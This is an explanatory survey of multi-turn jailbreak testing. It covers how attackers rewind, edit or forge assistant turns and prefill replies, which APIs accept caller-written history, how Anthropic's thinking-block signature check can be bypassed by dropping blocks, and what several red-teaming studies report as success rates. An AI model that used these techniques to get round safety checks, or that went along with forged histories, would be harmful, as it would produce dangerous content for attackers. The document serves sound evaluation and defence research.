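# Forged, Edited and Rewound Conversation History in Multi-Turn Jailbreak Tests

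## What an attacker can change in a conversation with a language model

A jailbreak is a way to make a language model produce something it would ordinarily refuse to. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) defines it broadly, as any method that circumvents a system's safety protocols. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as those for weapon recipes or fraud scripts, and a jailbreak test measures how well that training resists someone trying to defeat it. The tester lists harmful goals, gives an attacker (a person, a script or a second language model) access to the model being tested, called the target model, and has a judge decide whether the attacker achieved each goal.

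In a single-turn test, each attempt is one message. In a multi-turn test, the attacker holds a conversation, so it can approach the request gradually, react to refusals and build on what the target model has already written. Some multi-turn tests only let the attacker send the next message, while others also let it take messages back or write replies that the target model never gave.

### How a chat model receives a conversation

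A chat model has no memory of its own between requests. As Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unmasking Context Injection on Interactive Large Language Models*, it can continue a conversation only because software resends the earlier messages with each new user message.

The software sends a list of messages, each with a role label. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running language models, gives three common roles: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for instructions about how the model should behave, usually at the start of the list. Messages labeled "user" and "assistant" are called user turns and assistant turns. A template then converts the list into one continuous text, with markers that show where each message begins and whose it is. The markers vary, even between models built on the same base. At the end, the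 template adds a marker that opens a new assistant message, and the model continues the text from there.

The text of a conversation doesn't prove who wrote each message. Whoever keeps the message list may have put a message under the assistant label. With client-supplied history, the caller sends the full list with every request. With server-held history, the provider stores the list and the caller can extend it only through the provider's interface. OpenAI's *conversation state* documents both arrangements. OpenAI bills the earlier messages as input again even when its own servers supply them.

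### The formula for a turn

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write the target model's reply as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $M$ is the target model, $q_t$ is the attacker's message at step $t$, $r_t$ is the model's reply, and the vertical bar means "given". The history $H_{t-1}$ is the list of earlier exchanges from $(q_1, r_1)$ to $(q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$. Adding $(q_t, r_t)$ to this list gives $H_t$.

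The index $t$ counts exchanges of two messages each. Many papers call an exchange a "turn", including *PsychoPass* (2026), which profiles adversarial conversations. Its limit of eight turns therefore allows sixteen messages. The model's reply is usually sampled at random, so the same message after the same history can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. For this reason, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) write the reply as a sample from a probability distribution in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks.

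The formula assumes that $M$ wrote every reply $r$ in $H$ in answer to the message paired with it, given the preceding exchanges. If that holds, a success at step $t$ shows that an attacker can lead the model there from an empty conversation. If the attacker wrote some of the replies, the model still computes its next reply from the history in the same way, but a success shows only how the model continues a history that it might never have produced.

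### The operations on a history

To compare the operations, suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot whose system message tells the model not to give away endings. A customer asks what a certain detective novel is about ($q_1$). The model describes the lighthouse where the story takes place and adds that it will keep the ending to itself ($r_1$). The customer asks who the murderer is ($q_2$), and the model declines ($r_2$). The conversation now has four turns, or two exchanges, with one refusal. The customer is the attacker, and the goal is to get the murderer's name. The customer's next options depend on the history permissions, which are what a test lets an attacker do to the history.

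**Adding a user turn** is the only operation in the formula itself. The customer sends another question, and the model receives it along with all four earlier turns, including its own refusal.

**Rewinding** removes the latest exchange, or several, and continues from the earlier point. Another attempt at the same turn is a retry. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, rewound conversations by hand in ChatGPT and Gemini. When the model rejected a question, they used the edit button to reword and resend it. Editing a question in a chat product usually amounts to a rewind, since the old reply disappears along with the old question. The refusal is gone from the target model's history, but the attacker still knows about it. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, call this asymmetric memory and build an attack around it, in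 which a separate model keeps compact notes on what failed and why.

The assumption still holds after a rewind, at least when the attacker cuts from the end of the list. Cutting an exchange from the middle would leave later replies that the model wrote with the missing exchange in its context. Even after a clean rewind, the target model wrote every reply in the history, but the attacker chose which exchanges to keep. The attack that Novikova and colleagues describe keeps an exchange only if its risk score is higher than the highest score so far.

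**Restarting** means abandoning the conversation and opening a new one for the same goal. Russinovich and colleagues did this when a chat product offered no way to edit. No earlier replies remain, so the assumption holds trivially. Zhang and colleagues also use "restart" for rolling back to an earlier turn of the same conversation, which is a rewind.

**Editing a reply** changes the words of an assistant turn that the target model wrote. In *GRAF* (2025), a multi-turn attack, a second model removes safety warnings from the target model's answers, rephrases the core content and adds a new introduction and summary. The bookshop customer could likewise delete the sentence about endings from $r_1$. Editing breaks the assumption, although much of the wording may still be the model's.

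**Refusal replacement** swaps a real refusal for an invented harmless reply. The customer replaces $r_2$ with a friendly remark about the novel's reviews. With the next request, the model receives a conversation in which the customer asked for the murderer's name and was not refused.

**Forging a turn** means putting an assistant turn in the history that the target model did not write. Replacing a refusal is one example. An attacker can also invent a whole exchange, or fill the history before the target model has answered anything. Russinovich and Salem do this in their Context Compliance Attack, where an invented assistant turn discusses the sensitive subject and offers to continue, and the attacker's own message only accepts the offer. They attribute the weakness to client-supplied history. Forging also has ordinary uses, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that developers may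 write earlier assistant messages.

An attacker without access to the message list can still imitate earlier turns by typing them into a single chat message, because the model reads the history and the new message as one text. Wei and colleagues study this attack and find that the imitation does not have to copy the model's own markers exactly. The case is borderline because the imitation is still one user turn in the list, so a test that permits only messages also permits it.

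**Prefilling** places text at the start of the model's next reply, and the model must continue from it. As in forging, the attacker writes words under the assistant label, so people sometimes group the two together. But a forged earlier turn is a finished message followed by a user turn, and the model answers in a new message that can depart from the forged one. A prefill is the last message in the list and is left unfinished. According to Hugging Face, the software removes the marker that would close the message, so the model's next word continues the attacker's sentence.

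Prefilling an answer and forging an earlier turn also affect models that reason in writing before they answer differently. Prefilling closes the reasoning block before the model has written anything in it, whereas a forged earlier turn leaves the model free to reason about its next reply. Services can also treat the two separately. Anthropic rejects prefills on its newer models but still accepts earlier assistant turns that the caller wrote.

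A prefill leaves $H_{t-1}$ unchanged and sets the beginning of $r_t$. The assumption therefore fails one step later, when the partly prefilled reply joins the history.

The table shows each operation applied to the bookshop conversation. In every row, the system message stays first in the list, and the customer sends a new question, $q_3$, after the operation.

| Operation | What the target model receives | What only the attacker knows | Did the model write every earlier reply? |
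|---|---|---|---|
| Add a user turn | $q_1$, $r_1$, $q_2$, $r_2$, $q_3$ | Nothing about the conversation | Yes |
| Rewind | $q_1$, $r_1$, $q_3$ | The model refused $q_2$ | Yes |
| Restart | $q_3$ | The whole first conversation | Yes (there are none) |
| Edit a reply | $q_1$, $r_1$ without the sentence on endings, $q_2$, $r_2$, $q_3$ | The missing sentence | No |
| Replace the refusal | $q_1$, $r_1$, $q_2$, the remark on reviews, $q_3$ | The model refused $q_2$ | No |
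| Forge a new exchange | $q_1$, $r_1$, $q_2$, $r_2$, an invented question, an invented reply that takes back the refusal, $q_3$ | The last exchange never happened | No |
| Prefill | $q_1$, $r_1$, $q_2$, $r_2$, $q_3$, the first words of a reply | The attacker wrote those first words | Yes, until the new reply joins the history |

### Queries, judges and success rates

A target query is one request that the target model answers, whether or not the exchange stays in the history. A rewind removes an exchange from the history but does not reduce the query count. If the customer rewinds once and gets an answer to $q_3$, the history holds two exchanges but the model has answered three queries. Novikova and colleagues allow 20 target queries per run, including the rewound ones. A forged exchange lengthens the history without adding a query.

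The judge is the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Some judges answer yes or no, and others give a score that must reach a threshold (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 in *PsychoPass*). A judge may read only the latest reply or the whole history, and Zhang and colleagues allow either. If the attacker has written parts of the history, reading all of it is risky because the judge may mistake the attacker's words for the target model's.

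The number of successes a jailbreak test reports depends heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three models, making 150 cases. A judge that looked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted 144 successes, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4. Many of the 144 replies didn't answer the request; 31 of one model's 50 final replies just translated it back into English.

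The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which the judge counts the attack as successful. It is a share of goals and not of replies, as Nguyen and colleagues stress, so a goal that fell on the tenth attempt weighs as much as one that fell on the first. ASR@k makes the number of attempts explicit. For $n$ goals and $k$ runs at each,

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{\text{number of goals with at least one success in } k \text{ runs}}{n}$$

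and ASR@1 is the rate with a single run. The rate can only rise with $k$, and it can rise a great deal: a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts.

Results depend heavily on what counts as a run. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), another multi-turn attack, treats a whole conversation as one attempt and has the judge read only the last reply, but it also defines a variant in which every turn is a separate attempt. *The Great Pretender* (2026), which studies the randomness of jailbreak results, counts a goal as achieved only if all $k$ attempts succeed.

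Suppose an attacker makes three runs at each of ten goals. All three runs succeed for two goals, exactly one run succeeds for three goals, and no run succeeds for the other five. The same 30 runs then give an ASR@3 of 50%, a rate of 20% if all three runs must succeed, and a rate of 30% (9 of 30) if each run is counted separately.

### Three views on what a test should allow

Researchers disagree about which operations a fair test should allow. Some would let the attacker only send messages, so the target model writes every reply in the history and every refusal stays there. Others would also allow rewinding and restarting, since ordinary chat products let people reword a question or open a new chat. Still others would let the attacker write the entire history, including forged replies, because anyone using an interface where the client supplies the history can already do that.

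## Which services let the client write the conversation history

An attacker can forge an assistant turn only if the interface accepts one, so whether a jailbreak test should allow forged replies depends partly on what real services accept. This differs between providers, between a provider's chat product and its API, and, since 2026, between models from the same provider.

### Why most interfaces leave the history to the caller

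When the client supplies the conversation history, the provider can discard its own copy as soon as it has sent a reply. The next request contains every message the model needs, so any available server can answer it, and the provider doesn't have to store and look up millions of open conversations. Russinovich and Salem give scalability and efficiency as the reasons for this design.

Developers who manage the message list control what the model reads. They can summarize old messages when the conversation grows too long, delete outdated material, or add a sample reply that shows the model which format to follow. Anthropic already allowed developers to write "synthetic" assistant messages in May 2024, according to its *Request and response examples for the Messages API*, and many ordinary applications use this feature.

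When the server stores the conversation history, the caller doesn't have to resend it. Anthropic added this on 2 November 2026 as a beta feature called message threads. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) recommend threads for smaller requests and faster replies. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default but doesn't apply that limit to stored conversations.

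Keeping the history on a server doesn't by itself prevent forging. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* says a developer can start a stored conversation with up to 20 items, including assistant messages. OpenAI's documentation says such messages are "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions", so the API accepts the label without checking it. A script in *`responses` corrupts previous conversations `assistant` item*, a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, stores a hard-coded assistant message and then asks the model what the message was. Jan, which makes open-source chat software, is stricter in that nobody can change a stored item after creating it, but its *Create conversation items* still lists assistant messages among the items a caller can add.

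Chat products are more restrictive because their users get only a text box and a few buttons. In a blog post accompanying his paper with Salem, Russinovich writes that ChatGPT and Copilot are not susceptible to the Context Compliance Attack because they keep the conversation on their own servers. He infers this from their design and reports no test of either product. His argument holds as long as the product offers no way to write an assistant turn, but it doesn't cover the fake history that Wei and colleagues studied, in which the attacker types a made-up exchange into one ordinary message.

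### What callers could do in late 2026

The table covers programming interfaces only. "Branch" means continuing from an earlier point while the original continuation remains available.

| Interface | Date of evidence | Insert assistant turns | Edit earlier turns | Prefill the reply | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, caller sends the history | November 2026 | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI asks callers not to change the history behind saved reasoning | Unconfirmed | Yes, by sending a shorter list |
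| OpenAI, server stores the history | November 2026 | Yes, up to 20 items at a time | Only by deleting an item and adding another | Unconfirmed | Yes, from a stored response |
| Anthropic Messages API, caller sends the history | December 2026 | Yes | Yes, but newer models may require the caller to give up saved reasoning | Only on Claude 4.5 and earlier | Yes, by sending a shorter list |
| Google Gemini API | 2025 | Yes, in attack tests | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
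| Open-weight model on the caller's own machine | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI still offers its older interface, Chat Completions, which leaves the history to the caller, as OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* explains. The newer Responses interface also accepts a history from the caller. OpenAI's example is a knock-knock joke in which the developer writes the assistant's "Who's there?". The caller can instead use a stored conversation, or continue from an earlier response by giving its identifier. For stored conversations, OpenAI's *Items* lists four operations: create, delete, list and retrieve. None of them edits an item in place, but a caller can delete the latest reply and add a different one.

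The evidence on Google is older and less direct. Russinovich and Salem's attack, which needs an interface that accepts an invented assistant turn, succeeded on two Gemini models in 2025. *Multi-turn Attack Support*, Palo Alto Networks' guide to a commercial testing tool, lists Gemini among the targets for which the tool can either resend the history or rely on a server session. Neither source shows whether Google's current models accept a prefill or check for edits.

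An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download. Someone who runs the model on their own machine controls all the text that enters it, so they can perform all the operations.

### Anthropic's removal of prefills

Anthropic accepts prefills on Claude 4.5 and earlier models. On Claude 4.6 and all later models, the API returns an error if a request includes one. Fewer models accept prefills as Anthropic retires older ones. By 2 December 2026, it had retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and deprecated Opus 4.5, and the replacements it recommends for both reject prefills. Partner companies that host Claude set their own retirement dates, so an old model may remain available through them for longer.

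Developers mostly used prefills to set the format of an answer or to skip an introduction. Anthropic now recommends doing this with structured outputs, which force the reply to follow a given schema, or with an instruction in the system prompt. Anthropic also lists "fewer refusals" among the things a developer might want from a prefill. It gives no reason for the removal in its guide, so calling the removal a defense against jailbreaks would be a guess. The removal still takes a tool away from attackers, because a prefill guarantees the first words of the reply and an instruction in the system prompt, as Anthropic notes, does not.

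Callers may still invent earlier assistant turns. Anthropic's guide permits this without restricting it to particular models, and in its example for Claude Opus 5.5 the developer writes Claude's opening greeting. An attacker can't reuse a prefill attack from Opus 4.5 on Opus 5.5 through this API, but can at least send the same request if the attack relies on forged earlier turns.

### Anthropic's check on edited histories

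Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's API returns this reasoning to the caller as an encrypted "thinking block", and the caller sends the block back with the next request so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* required callers to return the blocks from the latest assistant turn unmodified, but this rule did not protect the surrounding messages.

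Since September 2026, Anthropic has also checked the messages before the block for some of its models, a feature it calls "preserved thinking". Each block carries a signature that ties it to the system prompt, the list of tools the model may use, and all earlier messages. When the caller sends the block back, the API compares those parts of the request with what the model received when it produced the block. If anything differs, the API rejects the request with an error.

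The check began with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's release notes for 1 September, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. The same cut-off applies to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released over the following weeks. The check covers every account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were released on 9 November.

The stated purpose is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that encrypting thinking blocks wasn't enough, because Claude can still read them, and a user could get Claude to print the reasoning in a block by editing the conversation that precedes it. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. A developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, describes the aim a little more broadly,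 as stopping anyone from replaying reasoning under different and possibly adversarial instructions. Neither page presents the check as a defense against forged replies.

It would be a weak one, because the caller can opt out. With one setting, the API removes the mismatched block and every later thinking block, then processes the request. A caller can also strip all the thinking blocks and resend only the visible text, which the developer guide recommends as a fallback. In both cases the model reads the edited conversation without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can make replies use significantly more tokens, the units of text it bills for, but an attacker may not mind the extra cost.

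Even with the check fully on, the published rules leave room for most of the operations in the bookshop example:

- **Rewinding** passes. The caller removes messages from the end, and every remaining block still has the same messages before it.
- **Adding an invented exchange** at the end should pass, since the rules allow both appended messages and assistant messages that the caller wrote.
- **Replacing the latest refusal** should also pass. The check looks at what precedes each block, and no block follows the replaced reply yet.
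- **Replacing an older refusal** fails if the caller keeps any thinking block from a later turn.
- **Inventing the history from the start** passes because it contains no thinking blocks, so the API has nothing to compare. Any block that the model then produces is tied to the invented history and remains valid as long as the caller doesn't change it.

These results follow from Anthropic's list of valid and invalid changes; the developer guide doesn't discuss jailbreaks that use forged turns.

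The check affects how a tester should describe an experiment. Suppose two researchers edit the same early reply in a conversation with Opus 5.5. One has an account from 2025, so the API accepts the edited history with the old thinking blocks. The other has an account from October 2026 and must drop the affected blocks to avoid an error. Both are testing the same model, but in the first case it also receives reasoning from before the edit. Using a reseller adds more uncertainty. OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers, states that enforcement for Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request.

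OpenAI may be moving in a similar direction. In its guide to conversation state, it asks callers who send back saved reasoning to preserve the history that produced it. OpenAI added this request between the editions of 4 October 2026 and 18 November. The guide doesn't mention an error for callers who ignore it.

### Why honest developers edit histories

Any defense against forged history must handle applications that change the history for good reasons. The most common reason Anthropic gives for adapting existing programs to its new check is compaction, replacing old messages with a summary so a long conversation fits within the model's limit. Programs also add and remove tools during a session, or add a reminder to one request and delete it from the next so reminders don't accumulate. All of these can change the text before a thinking block.

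Anthropic offers a replacement for each of them. Its servers can do the compaction, which doesn't trip the check because the API compares the conversation as the caller sent it, not the shortened copy. To change the tools, a developer declares the full set at the beginning, then adds messages that make a tool available or withdraw it. A temporary reminder can stay in the message list with a mark that hides it from the model after the current turn. Developers can also do the compaction themselves by summarizing the whole conversation in one new user message and continuing from there. This removes all the old thinking blocks, so it needs no changes. Keeping the recent turns word for word after a summary fails unless the developer removes the thinking blocks from those turns.

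Moving a conversation to another model is also a legitimate use, and Anthropic chose to drop the reasoning in this case rather than reject the request. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the API removes the thinking blocks that Fable 5.2 wrote and accepts the request. On several models, it does the same with thinking blocks created by an unrelated account. That rule protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to continue under a new account after a ban.

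### Server-held history and signatures as defenses

Russinovich and Salem propose two ways for a provider to stop forged replies. One is to keep the history on the server, build the model's input from that record, and ignore any other version. They acknowledge the significant cost of storing every conversation for every user, and Russinovich's blog post suggests keeping only limited state. The provider would also have to refuse assistant messages from the caller, as OpenAI's stored conversations show.

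The other proposal is to leave the history with the client but sign it. Russinovich and Salem consider this more scalable because the provider needs to keep only a secret key. They don't specify a protocol, but a simple one could work as follows. After each reply, the server computes a signature over the history so far,

$$s_t = \text{Sign}_K(H_t)$$

where $K$ is the secret key and $H_t$ is the list of exchanges up to and including the latest. The server sends $s_t$ to the client along with the reply $r_t$. With the next message, the client returns both $H_t$ and $s_t$, and the server answers only if they match. An attacker who changes a single word of $r_t$ needs a new signature and can't compute one without $K$.

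This would stop edited replies, replaced refusals and forged exchanges, but not rewinding. After a refusal at step $t$, the attacker still has the shorter history $H_{t-1}$ and its still-valid signature $s_{t-1}$, which the server issued one step earlier. To reject that pair, the server would have to record that it had already continued this history, so it would again have to store something about every conversation. Signatures would therefore confirm that the model wrote every reply in the history, but they couldn't show whether the attacker had left out a refusal. They also wouldn't prevent imitated turns inside a genuine user message.

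Strictly enforcing signatures would severely limit honest developers, who couldn't summarize old turns, correct a reply or supply a sample answer. They also couldn't continue a conversation with another company's model unless the companies agreed to accept each other's signatures. Anthropic's check is the closest thing in these interfaces to the signature proposal, and Anthropic still lets developers keep their edits if they give up the reasoning. That compromise protects against distillation, because distillers want the reasoning, but not against jailbreakers, who want the next reply and don't need the old reasoning.

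Neither proposal works against someone who runs the model on their own machine, because there is no provider to keep a record or check a signature. For such models, Russinovich and Salem suggest changing the architecture so that the model rejects a history without a valid signature. But the model would also have to sign its own new replies, or it couldn't continue a conversation. Anyone with the weights could look for the signing mechanism or try to remove the check through training. In his blog post, Russinovich calls the problem difficult to address completely. He also mentions filters on the model's inputs and outputs, which may catch harmful text whatever the history contains, although whoever runs the model can leave those out too.

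### What testing tools need to know about the history

A tool that automates multi-turn attacks has to account for whether the client or the service keeps the conversation history. Promptfoo, an open-source program for testing applications built on language models, has a setting for this named `stateful`. It is off by default, so Promptfoo sends the entire history with every turn. Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* tells users to turn it on if the system under test keeps its own history and should receive only the latest message. The user must then also set up session handling so that each message reaches the right conversation.

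Palo Alto Networks also distinguishes between stateless and stateful targets. For a stateless target, the user enters the name of the assistant role, and its tool builds the history and sends it with each request. For a stateful target, the user specifies where the session identifier appears in a response and where to insert it in the next request.

The wrong setting can change the experiment without causing an error. If the tool sends only the latest message to a target that keeps no history, each message starts a new conversation, and a gradual attack becomes a series of unrelated questions. If the tool sends the full history to a target that already stores it, the model's input may contain the earlier turns twice, once from the server's record and once in the new message. In either case, a low success rate could come from the configuration rather than the model's training.

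PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing toolkit, includes the Context Compliance Attack. The attack supplies a forged assistant reply, so it needs a target that accepts assistant turns from the caller. Microsoft classes it as single-turn because PyRIT sends only one prompt to the target model.

An attacker can rewind the conversation with either design. If the caller sends the history, the attacker leaves the last exchange out of the next request. Promptfoo does something similar after a refusal by going back to an earlier point in the conversation. With OpenAI's chained responses, the attacker continues from the response before the refusal, if OpenAI still has it. In an OpenAI stored conversation, the attacker can delete the refused exchange.

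A customer-service bot may offer none of these options. If it only accepts new messages within a session, the attacker must open a new session and resend the earlier messages, which takes extra target queries. For example, if the model refuses at the fifth exchange and the attacker wants five more attempts at that point, client-supplied history requires five queries. Opening a new session for each attempt requires 25, because the attacker must resend four messages before every retry.

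Resending the messages may not restore the same conversation either. The model samples its replies, so its new answers to the first four messages can differ from the old ones, and it may refuse a message it answered before. In the bookshop, the customer who starts over and asks about the novel again might get a description without the lighthouse, and a follow-up question about the lighthouse would no longer fit. The attacker may therefore have to change the later questions to fit the new replies.

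## Attackers who can only send messages

Under the narrowest rule, the attacker can only add user turns to the history. The target model writes every reply, and its refusals stay in the conversation. Users of a chat product have only this access if the provider stores the history and the product offers no way to change it.

The best argument for limiting attackers to sending messages is that the transcript of a successful attack then shows a failure that a user could cause in the same way. Developers can look for the reply where the model first began to comply and train against it.

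Keeping refusals also tests how a model behaves after it has refused. In the bookshop, the customer has to ask for the murderer's name again while the model can still read its own refusal. One model may then become more guarded while another may give in at the third request, and a test that lets the attacker delete the refusal doesn't show this difference.

An attack that succeeds when the attacker can only send messages also counts as a success under every looser rule, because an attacker who may edit the history can choose not to. But a model that withstands these attacks might still be vulnerable to an attacker with more permissions.

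### Scale AI's human testers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on four defended versions of Llama 3 8B by human testers from Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially. Two of the defenses, RR and CYGNET, alter the model's internal activations to interrupt harmful text. LAT trains the model against disturbances to those activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a reply.

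Most of the testers had already tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers with university degrees, and a few had university-level training in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. They worked through a chat interface that hid the model's internals and output probabilities, and they could not edit or prefill the model's replies. They could switch between three settings for how randomly the model sampled its words.

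The 240 goals came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per goal. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o then filtered out about 6% to 12% of the successes that reviewers had approved, depending on the defense. For comparison, the team ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a goal as achieved if any of them succeeded.

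| Defense | ASR, human testers | ASR, six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (reported by CYGNET's developers) |

The gap is large, but the number of turns is only one of the differences behind it. The human testers were also skilled and had up to half an hour each. More than nine in ten of their successes took more than one turn, which suggests that the conversation helped, but Li and colleagues didn't test people who were limited to a single message. In a separate experiment, testers questioned a model trained with "unlearning" to remove hazardous biological knowledge and recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions. They had no 30-minute limit, so this figure isn't comparable with the others.

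The study's description of its interface excludes edited replies and prefills, which fits the messages-only rule, but testers' comments in an appendix show that at least some of them could rewind conversations. One wrote that a single gibberish reply from RR spoiled everything after it, "requiring forking/restart to resume". Another described going back to the last reply that wasn't gibberish. A third suspected that LAT still had access to exchanges that forking appeared to have deleted, and asked about harmless topics, such as sheep in New Zealand, to separate one attempt from the next. The paper doesn't count how many successes followed a rewind, so its success rates can't be treated as messages-only results.

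The testers' comments support the point about refusals. Testers found it very hard to get LAT to be helpful again once it had refused, while one reported that DERTA could be persuaded after refusing. These are impressions from a few people, but a test that deleted every refusal would not have shown the difference.

CYGNET's measured attack success rate depends on whether attackers can continue after the defense detects harmful content. Its public chat site ended the conversation at that point, but Scale AI's testers used the API, where they could carry on. They achieved 169 of the 240 goals before the defense was triggered, which gives the 70.4% in the table, and another 17 afterward. Counting those 17 would raise the rate to 77.5%.

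All these figures describe research defenses on a small model from 2024. They say little about how today's commercial models would do.

### Persistence over fifty exchanges

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) is a more recent and cleaner example of the rule. Salmani and Lewis measured what happens when a user keeps asking. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. In each test, one copy of the model was the target, and another copy played the user, with instructions to pursue the harmful goal. Earlier requests and replies stayed in the history. Llama Guard 4, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged every reply.

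The conversations are shorter than a reader might assume from the paper's numbers. Salmani and Lewis number the messages from 0, so "depth 11" is the target model's sixth reply and "depth 101" is its fifty-first. If each exchange counts as one turn, these conversations have 6 and 51 turns.

The short conversations branched, with two replies to the opening request, two follow-ups to each reply, and so on, which produced $2^{11} = 2048$ complete paths for each of ten random seeds. Every reply counted toward the average and nobody picked the branches that worked, so this branching differs from an attacker's rewinding. The long conversations had no branches, and there were 2,500 for each model and request.

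| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These are shares of replies at one point in the conversation, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give an ASR. The conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply could be higher than the share of unsafe replies at any single depth. But this measure has the advantage of showing that the average reply itself became less safe, whereas an ASR can rise just because the attacker gets more attempts.

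The study doesn't show why the target model's replies got worse, because conversation length, repeated requests and the model's own earlier concessions all increased together. Llama Guard rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time, rating about half or more of them safe after depth 30 to 40, while the target model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history matters, but they note that a harmless-looking follow-up can still pursue a harmful goal. They also acknowledge that an increasingly hostile conversation may influence the judge. Two requests are too few to show how common the decline is.

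Even so, the result supports the messages-only view. A test without rewinds or forged replies wasn't too easy on these three models, even though the attacker was no more capable than the target.

### Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn tests

Both studies so far used fairly small models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in the subject. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models, with tactics including role-play, gradual escalation and rewording a request after a refusal.

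Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in single-turn tests and from 7.89% to 88.30% in multi-turn tests. Some models were much more vulnerable over multiple turns, with rates rising from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. Customers choose this setting, and it mattered more than most differences between models.

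Amazon's three Nova models had lower multi-turn rates than single-turn rates, unlike the other models. Nova Lite's multi-turn rate was 28.87%, almost 35 percentage points below its single-turn rate. An attacker who can hold a conversation can always open with the single-turn prompt, so allowing more turns can't make a model safer. The two tests must therefore differ in something besides the number of turns, such as the goals, the prompts or the scoring. The increases for the other models could partly have the same cause. The comparison does show that a low rate on the single-turn test doesn't predict a low rate on the multi-turn one.

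Conley and Chang also don't state the rules for conversation history. They say that the attacker can adapt across turns, but not whether it can take back a message or whether refusals stay in the conversation. An attacker could reword a request after a refusal in either case. Their multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, not of goals, and conversations average nearly five attacks each. The figures therefore can't count as evidence of what an attacker achieves with messages alone.

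### Automated attacks that keep refusals

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) states its history rule more clearly. It describes an automated attack from Meta designed to imitate ordinary users, who rarely perfect a single prompt and instead try several ways of asking within one conversation. An attacker model is given a harmful goal and descriptions of seven known techniques, such as fictional framing or asking for a safe and an unsafe answer side by side. Before each message, it writes down what it observes in the last reply, how close it is to the goal and which technique it will try next. It sends the target model only the message, not these notes.

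GOAT's published algorithm appends every reply to the target model's history and never removes one, so refusals stay. Each conversation lasts at most five exchanges, a limit chosen to fit the target model with the shortest context. The judge checks every reply, and one harmful reply is enough for a success. On 100 goals from JailbreakBench, another public collection, GOAT reached an ASR@10 of 97% against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo.

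But the ten runs behind an ASR@10 are separate conversations of up to five exchanges each, so a refusal stays in the history only until the next run begins. The 97% therefore applies to an attacker who can't rewind but can open nine new chats and send up to 50 messages per goal. For an attacker confined to one conversation, the relevant figure is ASR@1.

Two tests can follow the same history rule and still produce very different results. Novikova and colleagues ran GOAT as a comparison for their own attack. With the larger of their two attacker models, its ASR@5 against Llama 3 8B was 2.2% on goals from HarmBench and 20% on a smaller set of 15 goals. Pavlova and colleagues had reported an ASR@10 of at least 85% for every model they tested, including Llama 3 8B. Pavlova and colleagues used an attacker model trained to help regardless of safety, whereas Novikova and colleagues used Mistral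 Large, a general-purpose commercial model. The goals, judge, conversation length and number of runs also differed, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed.

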